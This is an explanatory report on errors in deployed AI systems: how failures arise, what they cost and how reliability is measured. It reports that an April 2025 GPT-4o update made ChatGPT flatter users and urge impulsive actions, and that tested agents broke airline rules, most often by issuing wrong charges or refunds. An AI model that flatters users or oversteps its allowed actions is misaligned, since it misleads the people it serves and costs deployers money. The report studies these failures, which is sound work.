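# Errors in deployed AI systems: what they cost, and why developers cannot always explain them

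## How a deployed AI system is put together and what counts as a failure

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software, instructions, tools and people that turn it into a product in use. Companies use these systems to answer customers, write code and summarise documents, and increasingly to take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a database. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists medical misdiagnoses, faulty legal briefs and financial losses among the documented results of these systems' mistakes, and adds that even a model's developers often cannot meaningfully explain its behaviour.

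A model is one part of an AI system, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, content filters and links to other applications. A developer is a company that trains a model, and a deployer is one that puts it to use. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while an airline that rents a model for its help desk is only a deployer.

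### How a language model is made and how it answers

A language model is a neural network that continues text. The network consists of simple computing units in layers, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. Current models have billions of weights. Training sets their values, usually in three stages.

Developers first pretrain the model. Software splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months and, according to Bengio and colleagues, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully.

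In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on requests paired with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. The model generates responses to a prompt, and developers rate each one using reward signals. They then update the model's weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How much each signal counts affects how the trained model behaves.

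These later stages can change a model's behaviour even when they use little computation. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, took 3,640 units of computation for pretraining, 4.9 for fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. The two later stages, which turned a text predictor into an assistant, used less than 2 per cent as much computation as pretraining. Yet people who compared answers preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to a model with 175 billion that had not gone through these stages. The later stages' share of computation has probably risen since, because developers now get more of their improvements from them.

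Once training ends, the weights stay fixed until the next update. To answer a question, the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that before each draw, the software keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping when their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

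For example, suppose a customer asks how long she has to request a refund. The right answer is 30 days, and the reply so far ends with "within". The model gives "30" a probability of 0.93, "60" a probability of 0.06, and all other tokens a combined 0.01. A threshold of 0.99 keeps "30" and "60" and discards the rest. After rescaling, the chance of drawing "60" is 0.06 ÷ 0.99, or about 6 per cent. If a thousand customers ask, around sixty will get the wrong deadline, in a sentence as fluent as the correct one. A deployer can often set the software to take the most probable token every time. This removes the random draw, but if the model gives "60" the highest probability, every customer who asks will get the wrong deadline.

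Many current models also generate working text, called reasoning or a chain of thought, before the final answer. They generate this text the same way as the answer, one token at a time.

### One question, from the customer's screen to the reply

Suppose the airline uses such a model in a chat assistant, and a customer asks whether he can claim a reduced bereavement fare after he has travelled.

The airline's software receives the question and places the system prompt before it, along with any earlier messages in the conversation. The system prompt contains the airline's standing instructions (discuss only our flights, keep it short, never promise compensation). The software then searches the airline's policy documents and adds the passages that seem to match, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval lets a model use documents that were not in its training data, but the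 answer is only as current as those documents. Türkoğlu cites a small test in which a system with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia correctly answered 70 per cent of questions about 2016's world leaders, but 4 per cent of those about 2018's. A model can also give a wrong answer when the documents are correct. On tasks where the facts were in the supplied text, InstructGPT added unsupported information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Newer models still do this, but less often.

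The assembled text goes to the serving system, the programs and chips that run the model. This system picks a server, carries out the calculation and makes the random draws. The output may be a reply or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that the airline's software recognises and executes. A tool call might, for example, request a booking lookup. The result is added to the text, and the model runs again. A model that works through a series of such calls is called an agent.

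A person makes the final decision on some actions. The airline might let the assistant answer questions on its own but send every refund above $200 to a clerk for approval.

### Four places where a failure can arise

A deployed AI system includes the trained model, the software that serves it, the product built around it, and the people and procedures involved. Failures have occurred in all of these parts.

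One example of a failure in the trained model is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of the model.

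In August and September 2025, faults in the serving software gave some users of Anthropic's Claude models worse answers. Anthropic found three bugs. One, in the step that picks out the most probable tokens, sometimes dropped the top one. With the invented figures above, "30" would be dropped and the customer would read "60", and anyone looking at the reply would blame the model. Another bug sent requests to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, while on Amazon's cloud service the peak for that model was 0.18 per cent. How often a model fails can therefore depend on which service a customer uses to reach it.

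Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* concerns problems in March and April 2026 with a programming assistant, the product built around the model. The serving software worked properly throughout. The company had lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons. Another change was meant to clear old reasoning once, after an idle hour, but it cleared it again at every later turn, so the assistant seemed forgetful. A new line in the system prompt, which capped the length of replies, lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 per cent.

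Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) illustrate the role of people and procedures with a hypothetical case in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. No component appears to have failed. A human check may not catch such an error, because people tend to over-rely on automated output. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, cited by Bengio and colleagues, people working with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort or when they were well disposed towards AI. A clerk who approves forty refunds an hour is therefore probably a weaker safeguard than the written procedure implies.

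As the maintenance case shows, one failure can be assigned to several places in the system. Someone could have deleted the old document, the model could have flagged its date, or the technician could have checked. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) instead sorts fifteen kinds of failure into reasoning, input and context, and system and operations, while Pan and colleagues use four levels, from a single component up to networks of agents and their governance. Sorting failures by place is useful because it shows who can repair them. The airline can rewrite its prompt, replace a document or retrain its clerks, but it cannot change the weights of a model it rents.

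How far an investigator can trace an error also depends on where it arose. When an ordinary program prints a wrong deadline, someone can in principle trace the error to a line of code that a person wrote. Anthropic's engineers did this with the vanishing reasoning, although it took them more than a week. But nobody wrote the rule by which a model gives "60" a probability of 0.06. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that developers design "the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats a colleague's description of such systems as grown more than built.

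### What counts as a failure

A wrong refund deadline is an easy case. Plenty of others are not, and a company that has never written down what its system should do will end up arguing about each one. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability means something only when it states three things together: what counts as failing at the system's job, the conditions in which it is meant to work, and the evidence that it does work there. Older engineering standards contain the same parts. The definitions that NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes over from international standards tie reliability to given conditions and a given period, and validation to objective evidence for a specific intended use. (NIST is the US standards institute.)

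The airline might state that its assistant answers fare questions according to the policy in force that day, and that it may read the customer's booking but not change it. The assistant would serve customers who write in English or French about their own trips. As evidence, the airline would test the assistant on 500 past questions before every change and check a random sample of live conversations every week.

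Defining a system's job requires deciding whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues define reliability by what the developer or the user intends, and these can differ. Users in a small trial seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI judged it a failure and could point to its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, which discourages flattery. European Union law limits a company's freedom to define the job. The AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, base a system's intended purpose on the provider's sales materials and promotional statements as well as its technical documents, so an advertisement that promises help in any language expands the job.

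Whether a mistake counts against a claim about a system depends on the conditions the claim covers. A wrong answer in Portuguese is not evidence against a claim about how an airline's assistant performs in English and French. It may still be a problem for the airline if it was foreseeable that Portuguese speakers would use the assistant and nothing stopped them.

Test results apply only to the exact configuration that the company tested, so Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes. Even a small change can matter, as when a single line about reply length made Claude Code measurably worse.

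Whether a system has failed also depends on how it reaches its result. An airline assistant that opens another passenger's record has failed even if it then quotes the right fare, while handing a question to a clerk counts as a success when the assistant finds no clear policy. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning text before it is unsound. This standard is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a fluent chain of thought can be a justification after the fact. A log of which records the system opened is more reliable evidence.

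### Loud failures, silent failures and harm

In a loud failure, the service stops, an error message appears, and somebody gets an alert. In a silent failure, the system returns a fluent but wrong answer while the usual technical indicators look normal.

Counts of reported failures overrepresent the obvious ones, because people report what they notice. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) covers 705 failures reported by people who ran open models, ones whose weights anyone can download, on their own equipment. Crashes made up 61.1 per cent of these reports, but that does not show that they are the most common failure. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a fault that users could easily miss, in which the software drops a whole turn of the conversation when two requests arrive at once in the same session. The model then generates a slightly less coherent reply, which cannot be distinguished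 from ordinary random variation without examining the conversation's content. All silent faults are hard to notice for this reason, since a model's answers vary randomly anyway and a few worse ones do not stand out. Early complaints about Claude in August 2025, for example, looked to Anthropic like the normal variation in user feedback.

A failure can be loud to customers but not to the developer. The remaining bug from that summer occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Any customer would see that at once, but Anthropic added an automatic test for unexpected characters only afterwards.

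An error is also distinct from the harm it causes. In November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could apply for the bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. (Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model.) The error caused harm because Moffatt believed the answer, spent 1,630.36 Canadian dollars on two flights, and could not get back the difference between that and the bereavement fare. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal set the damages at $650.88. The chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy, so the same error might have caused no loss if Moffatt had opened the link before booking.

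The AI Act's definition of a serious incident separates the malfunction from the harm. It requires a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to a listed harm such as a death or serious damage to property. With an agent, there are fewer steps between the error and the harm. If the assistant cancels the booking or sends the money itself, the harm can happen without a customer believing a wrong answer, and nobody gets the chance to open the link first.

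## Estimating what errors cost

Most of the large sums that people quote for AI mistakes come from surveys of executives. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) reported that 99 per cent of the companies it surveyed had lost money to AI-related risks, with an average loss of $4.4 million. Court records and company statements mostly show far smaller amounts, though one model's bad forecasts cost its owner more than $300 million in 2021. Nobody has a reliable total, but a company can estimate what its own system's errors cost. That estimate may depend almost entirely on how often a rare, severe error happens.

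### What the surveys counted

EY's 975 respondents were senior executives with some responsibility for AI, and they answered anonymously online in the summer of 2025. Their companies were in 21 countries and each had more than $1 billion in annual revenue. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* puts the combined loss at $4.3 billion, and Sterling's Reuters report, *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows*, puts it at $4.4 billion. Both totals are roughly the average loss multiplied by the number of respondents.

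These are executives' estimates. EY calls the average conservative, but it sorts companies into bands, such as losses of $1 million or less and losses of more than $10 million, so respondents probably picked a range rather than looking up an amount in their accounts. The $4.4 million average is less than 0.5 per cent of a year's revenue for any company in the sample.

The bigger problem is that EY counted losses that errors may not have caused. The most common risks behind the losses were non-compliance with AI regulations (57 per cent of respondents), harm to sustainability goals (55 per cent) and biased outputs (53 per cent). Only biased outputs are clearly model errors. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk*, which covers the 100 British firms in the survey, describes the sustainability problem as high energy use. That is a cost of running AI, and it would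 remain even if the models made no errors.

Another EY article, *AI risk is already hitting the P&L. What do CFOs do next?*, gives slightly different figures: 98 per cent of companies had losses, and the average loss was $4.9 million. The first kind of loss it lists is time and capital sunk into pilots that never become products. Failed pilots alone could bring the share of companies with losses close to 100 per cent. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells failure analysis, cites an S&P Global finding that organisations scrap 46 per cent of their AI projects between proof of concept and broad adoption. If each project ran that risk independently, a company that tried six would have a 98 per cent chance of scrapping at least one. Scrapped projects are ordinary for new technology, and they are little guide to how often a working system gives a wrong answer.

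For its newest survey, EY worked with the research firm Oxford Economics to question 1,754 business and government leaders about agents. Of these, 99 per cent reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required somebody to step in, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). A near miss may take up only a few minutes of someone's time, and EY did not ask how severe the problems were. Most organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action said they had stopped every such action before it took effect. The authority agents now have is a better reason for concern. They can initiate financial transactions at 21 per cent of the organisations surveyed and sign contracts at 19 per cent.

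A survey by GoTo, which sells communications and remote-support software, comes closer to the question because the company asked about mistakes. GoTo's *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026) covers 1,250 IT decision-makers in ten countries, surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 25 per cent said that AI mistakes had negatively affected customers or clients, 23 per cent that they had affected the company financially, and 16 per cent that they had seriously disrupted operations. GoTo gives no amounts, so a $200 refund and a lost contract count the same. About three-quarters of respondents did not report a financial effect, which is hard to reconcile with EY's 99 per cent unless the two firms asked about different things.

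Employees may also be inflating the count of AI errors. In GoTo's companion survey of 1,250 office workers, 17 per cent admitted blaming AI for a mistake of their own. But 14 per cent said they had reported an AI error to a manager and been told to keep quiet, which suggests that some errors go uncounted. IT leaders who answer surveys know only about the mistakes that somebody noticed, reported and attributed to AI.

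Both firms sell products that address the problems they surveyed. EY advises companies on AI governance and launched a set of risk-management products four months before its survey came out. It reports that companies with real-time monitoring were 34 per cent more likely to see better revenue growth, and that companies with losses above $10 million had fewer of the right controls (4.5 out of 10, against 6.4 for those that lost $1 million or less). Controls may prevent losses, but it is equally possible that well-run companies have both more controls and fewer losses, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations. GoTo's report recommends AI tools that monitor systems and support staff, much like the ones it sells. Both firms therefore had reason to choose questions that would make the problem look large and solvable, though this does not make the answers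 false.

### The $67 billion figure

Trade magazines and marketing sites give a still larger figure. In an article about an analysis by Loopex Digital, a marketing firm, the business technology magazine Interface writes that AI errors and rework cost businesses over $67 billion a year. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, cites "multiple studies" as its source for $67 billion in losses for 2024.

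The figure of $67.4 billion in AI losses appears to come from one website, AllAboutAI, which reviews AI tools. DesignRush's *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight* credits the figure to Four Dots, a marketing agency, which credits AllAboutAI. Spivack's *The Hidden Cost Crisis* also credits AllAboutAI, but presents it as the result of "recent comprehensive studies". None of these versions gives a sample, a definition of a loss or a calculation.

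The $67.4 billion figure has also changed meaning as writers repeated it. Spivack gives it as the global loss in 2024 from hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In Interface, it is a yearly cost of errors and rework in general. Until someone publishes a method, the figure is not evidence of anything, and risk assessments should not use it.

Four Dots at least shows how it built its estimate. It says employees spend 4.3 hours a week checking AI output and prices that time at about $14,200 per employee per year, which works out at roughly $64 an hour. Checking is a real cost, and the surveys of losses probably miss most of it. But Four Dots calls the whole amount overhead, even though drafts by human colleagues also need checking. The same page advertises a product that runs each question through five models to catch their mistakes.

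### Losses with a record behind them

The largest documented loss in this section predates ChatGPT. In 2021 the American property company Zillow was buying homes to resell and used a model to forecast their sale prices. The forecasts were too high. Zillow wrote down the value of its unsold homes and closed the home-buying business. Exponent, which does not name Zillow, puts the cost at more than $300 million.

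The Zillow case shows how the same kind of error can become far more expensive when a system's job changes. Zillow had published automated home valuations on its website for years. A wrong valuation there misinformed visitors, but Zillow had not staked its own money on it. Once the company was buying houses based on forecasts, it paid for every overestimate itself. The system was a forecasting model, not a language model, so the case is not evidence of how reliable chatbots are. But a similar change takes place when a deployer lets an assistant that used to explain the refund policy send refunds.

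The recent cases involving language models concern much smaller sums. AB magazine reports that in October 2025 Deloitte Australia had to refund part of its fee to a government department after delivering a report with invented citations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, so the refund was less than that. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found that only 5 of the 45 citations in a KPMG report about AI agents were accurate, according to the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026). The OECD entry records harm to KPMG's reputation and to the organisations the report misdescribed, but no sum of money. For firms that sell their credibility, reputational damage could exceed any refund, but nobody outside the firm can see how many clients it lost.

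Courts have produced the best public record of AI errors. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually citations to cases that do not exist. Vaquill (2026), a legal data seller that analysed the database, reported that it listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. The total was 2,041 on 14 September, according to EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026* (2026), so the database grew by more than five decisions a day between those dates.

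Of the American entries in that count, 885 involve people who represented themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Some entries record only a warning, so the count is not the number of lawyers punished, though people often quote it that way. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyer entries and a sum of money in 158. The median sum was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

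Vaquill's counts give an upper limit on the total amount. Half of the 158 sums are $3,000 or less, and 69 are $5,000 or more. Even if all 69 were as large as the largest, the total would be less than $8 million. That figure covers only penalties and fee awards against American lawyers in decisions that Charlotin found. It leaves out the hours that judges and opposing lawyers spent looking for cases that do not exist, and any harm to the clients.

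The sums also partly reflect how the lawyers behaved after the errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided in February 2026, an appeals court imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, in June, another appeals court ordered lawyers to pay $2,500 each and barred them from practising before it for six months. The suspension may well have cost them more than the fine, but a total of the fines would not include it.

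In all these cases the recorded cost fell on whoever had put the output to use. Zillow lost money as both developer and deployer, because it had built the model it relied on. Deloitte and the lawyers were users of AI tools, and they paid because their names were on the work. Air Canada paid as a deployer, though the tribunal in the Moffatt case ordered it to pay only C$812.02, including interest and fees. None of the recorded sums fell on a company that supplies models to others. In the American lawyer entries, a court could seldom have charged the supplier, since 466 of the 587 list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Third parties also bore costs, including the Australian department that received an unreliable report and the opponents who had to answer invented cases, but most of these costs have no recorded figure.

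### Why there is no total

Listed companies have to tell investors about significant risks and losses, so their filings would be a natural place to look for the total cost of AI errors. For *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector*, a study by Oxford Economics with the IT services company HCLTech, Cone and Alfi (2026) searched filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for mentions of AI incidents at financial firms. According to HCLTech, the study found no explicit reference to any, although the firms mentioned AI as a risk more and more often. These mentions were generic warnings that could apply to any company, such as that AI may produce inaccurate results.

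Nearly every large company could have lost money to AI without any of them mentioning it. A loss of $4.4 million is too small to matter much to investors in a company with billions in revenue, and the company may have recorded it as customer refunds, staff time or legal fees without noting that a model was involved. Companies also have an interest in disclosing no more than they must. The absence of such losses from the filings is therefore weak evidence that losses are small, but somewhat better evidence that very large ones are uncommon, because a loss of Zillow's size is difficult to leave out.

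Public incident databases do not fill the gap. Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, criticise them for relying on volunteers and recording incidents inconsistently. One of them, the AI Incident Database, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 the year before, according to EliteContentMarketer, which cites Stanford's *AI Index*. More incidents, more use of AI or more press attention could each explain the rise, and the count does not measure cost. Alfi and Cone propose that firms record each incident's type, cause, and direct and indirect costs in a common format. They had not yet tested the scheme with people in the industry. HCLTech, which backed the study, presumably has a commercial interest in helping companies adopt it.

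Without agreed categories, people can add almost anything to the tally, as the outages of November 2026 illustrate. Within about a week, Americans had trouble reaching bank accounts and email, and the aviation regulator, the FAA, halted flights nationwide. The website Downdetector received nearly six million problem reports in seven days, its highest weekly total in a year. The homeland security secretary suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the outages.

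The companies gave other explanations, which Walker (2026) collected in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug. Microsoft cited a months-old bug together with increased traffic and reduced server capacity, and the FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Walker also found that there had been three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five, so the bad week was less unusual than it felt.

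AI does seem to have contributed to some of these failures. Models now find security flaws much faster than before, and companies are hurrying to patch them before attackers use similar models to break in. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the bank outages and to a failure at the National Security Agency. This need not contradict Chase, since a hurried patch can introduce a bug.

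Even so, a bad patch for a real flaw is not an error by a deployed AI system in the sense used here. The model correctly identified the flaw, and the failure came when people installed the patch without testing it enough. If an investigation showed that a model had written a faulty patch or urged a dangerous one, the resulting outage would count as a cost of AI error. Forlini notes that nobody yet knows what information the AI tools gave to the people who approved the changes. Each successful patch also closes a hole that an attacker could have used, a benefit to weigh against the damage. For now, an estimate of the cost of AI errors should leave out both the outages and the 1,000 contractors that Bank of America hired to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, though both belong in an estimate of what AI as a whole costs society.

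### Working out an expected cost

A company does not need a world total to decide whether its own safeguards are worth the money. It needs an expected cost, meaning the average it would pay per month over a long period:

*expected cost = (cases × error rate × share not caught × cost per error) + (severe errors per month × cost per severe error)*

Suppose an airline's assistant handles 100,000 cases a month and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. These figures, and those that follow, are invented for illustration. Existing checks catch 30 per cent of the 2,000 errors. The other 1,400 reach customers and cost $40 each in refunds and staff time, or $56,000 a month. About once a month, the assistant also makes a severe error, such as wrongly cancelling a batch of bookings, which costs $500,000.

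The airline could pay people to review every case before the answer goes out. At $1.50 a case, this would cost $150,000 a month. We assume the reviewers would stop 70 per cent of both kinds of error.

| Expected monthly cost | No review | Every case reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | $56,000 | $16,800 |
| Severe errors | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| Reviewers | $0 | $150,000 |
| Total | $556,000 | $316,800 |

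Review saves the airline about $239,000 a month, but only because of the severe error. If there were only ordinary errors, the airline would spend $150,000 to prevent $39,200 of losses. Review breaks even when severe errors happen about once every three months, and loses money if they happen once a year.

This is a problem because the frequency of severe errors is the figure the airline is least likely to know. It can estimate the 2 per cent from a few hundred sampled conversations, but a severe error that happens a few times a year will probably never appear in such a sample. The airline can also only guess what a severe error would cost until one happens. So two managers could agree on every other figure and still reach opposite conclusions about review.

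The assumption that reviewers stop 70 per cent of errors is also generous. At $1.50 a case and a labour cost of $30 an hour, a reviewer has three minutes per case, and 98 of every 100 cases contain no error, so reviewers are likely to rely too much on the assistant. If they stop less than about 27 per cent of errors, the airline would be better off without them, even if a severe error occurred every month.

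The airline would probably do better still by reviewing selectively. Suppose the severe errors all arise in the 5,000 cases a month in which the assistant cancels a booking or sends money. Reviewing only those costs $7,500. If reviewers still stop 70 per cent of the severe errors, the total falls to about $213,500, well below the cost of reviewing everything. Most of the gain comes from knowing where an expensive mistake can happen, which the airline can work out from the list of actions it allows the assistant to take.

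An expected cost is an average, and the actual cost in any one month can be far from it. In this example the airline pays about $56,000 in a quiet month and more than $1 million in a month with two severe errors. A large airline can absorb that loss, but a small travel agency might not survive it. The agency could sensibly spend more on prevention than the formula would justify, or buy insurance.

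### Compared with people, and with the gains

The calculation so far counts every error as a loss caused by AI, although the airline's clerks also make mistakes. If they got 3 per cent of the same cases wrong, and the same share went undetected at the same cost per error, their mistakes would cost $84,000 a month. Switching to the assistant would then save $28,000 a month, before counting wages. The lack of such a comparison is the strongest reason to distrust most of the figures above. EY, GoTo and the court database all count what went wrong with AI in use, and none has a matching count for the same work done without it.

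The 2,184 legal decisions cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people now prepare with AI without incident. Lawyers also misquoted and miscited cases long before 2022, and nobody has a good figure for how often. More than half of the American entries involve people without a lawyer, some of whom may have had no help other than a chatbot.

The gains are real too, although companies measure them about as badly as the losses. In the same EY survey, 79 per cent of executives reported better efficiency and productivity, but only 48 per cent reported cost savings. EY's innovation chief told Reuters that companies were using the time saved to do more work. Office workers told GoTo that AI saved them 2.3 hours a day, while 43 per cent of the IT leaders said their company was not measuring the return on its AI tools very well. GoTo also claims that American businesses could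 gain another $2.9 trillion a year, which it calculates by assuming that each of 102.5 million knowledge workers could save a further 13 hours a week and multiplying those hours by an average wage. GoTo at least states its assumptions, but its total is no more trustworthy than the $67 billion figure.

Some of the time saved is also offset by extra work for other people. In a GoTo survey, 59 per cent of employees said they review AI-generated work by colleagues or staff, and most of those said it takes longer to review than human work. A company estimating how much time AI saves should therefore subtract the extra time spent on review.

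The comparison with people also has to cover severe errors. A clerk who misremembers the refund deadline misleads only the customers she speaks to, while a model can give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks. An assistant could therefore have a lower average error rate than the clerks and still expose the airline to a larger single loss.

Driving is one of the few fields where researchers have compared the harm caused by an AI system with the harm caused by people doing the same task. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared crashes per mile for Waymo's driverless taxis up to January 2025 with those for human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles. The taxis had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or seriously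 hurt someone. The biggest difference was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent lower (uncertainty range 87 to 99 per cent).

The researchers worked for Waymo, but they took the crash reports from a federal database to which companies must report. The study is persuasive mainly because it includes miles driven for both the automated cars and human drivers, so their crash rates can be compared. Like the airline, it has trouble measuring rare events. American drivers cause roughly one death for every 80 million miles, so 56.7 million miles is too little driving to compare deaths, the most serious outcome.

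Hardly any company that deploys a chatbot has figures like these, and the figures on human errors are the easiest to lose. An airline that wants to know whether its assistant makes fewer mistakes than its clerks has to sample the clerks' answers while they are still doing the job.

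## Measuring how often the system fails

An airline that grades a sample of its assistant's answers will probably reduce the grades to one average, such as 80 per cent correct. One assistant with that average might handle 80 of 100 kinds of request correctly every time and always fail on the other 20, while another might get each kind right four times in five. The airline can send the 20 kinds of request that the first assistant fails on to a clerk, but it can't do this for the second, which might fail in any conversation. The average also gives a clumsy reply the same weight as a wrongly cancelled booking.

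Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measuring reliability separately from the average score. They borrow their approach from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where engineers study how a machine behaves over repeated use and how bad its failures can get. Their twelve measures cover four dimensions. Consistency is whether the system does the same thing when given the same task again. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change in ways that should not matter, such as a reworded request, a date in a new format or a tool that times out. Predictability is whether users can tell from the system's stated confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Safety, which the researchers define narrowly, is how often the system breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

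### The same task five times

To measure consistency, a tester runs each task several times and works out *p*, the share of runs that succeed. Rabanser and colleagues then calculate:

*outcome consistency = the average, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)²*

A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. One that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Since a system that fails every time also scores 1, the score is useful only alongside the average success rate.

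The table compares the two assistants described above over five tries at each kind of request. The figures for the second assistant assume that the tries are independent.

| | Always right on 80 kinds of request, always wrong on 20 | Right 80% of the time on every kind |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| At least one success in five tries | 80% | 99.97% |
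| Five successes in five tries | 80% | 33% |

The second assistant is nearly perfect for a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, but it is the worse choice for an airline. If five passengers made the same refund claim, all five would get the right answer only a third of the time, and a passenger who was refused could fairly complain that another passenger got the refund.

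Running each task only five times inflates the score. A task with a true success rate of one half should score 0, but it cannot succeed exactly half the time in five runs, so it scores 0.2 on average. More runs per task reduce this error.

### Results for fifteen models

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. Tau-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the model talks to customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

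Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and changed the tools' names and data formats. After each task, they asked the model how confident it was. They also used a language model to search the records for broken rules. Where a model allowed it, they turned off random token sampling, so the remaining variation came from small numerical differences in the servers' calculations.

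Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency stayed weak, and models that could solve a task often failed on a repeat attempt. They tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied a lot, which makes costs hard to budget. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their behavior varies more.

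Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but some, surprisingly, failed when the instruction was merely reworded. An airline that tests its assistant only on questions written by its own staff could easily miss this weakness, because customers will phrase the same questions differently.

The improvements were clearest in calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, and in obeying rules. The newest models broke far fewer of the airline's rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and serious violations were rare. In every model, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which directly costs the deployer money.

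Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Their safety score still has some of this problem. It multiplies the frequency of violations by their severity, weighted 0.25 for minor, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for serious, and subtracts the result from 1. An assistant therefore scores 0.99 whether it commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of tasks or a serious one in 1 per cent. The paper also reports frequency and severity separately, and a deployer should ask for both.

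Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about all agents. The 26 airline tasks, run five times each, give 130 ordinary runs per model, which is too few to reveal much about rare errors. The researchers used one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and a different one might have changed the results. The model that looked for violations can make mistakes. Turning off the random draw may have made some models look more consistent than they are in products that leave it on. The study predates the strongest current models, so its findings about consistency may be somewhat out of date.

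Models looked noticeably better calibrated on the 26 clean tau-bench tasks than on the full set, which includes faulty ones. When the answer key is wrong, a grader will mark a confident, correct model as overconfident. An airline that builds a test from 500 past questions should have somebody check the expected answers first.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

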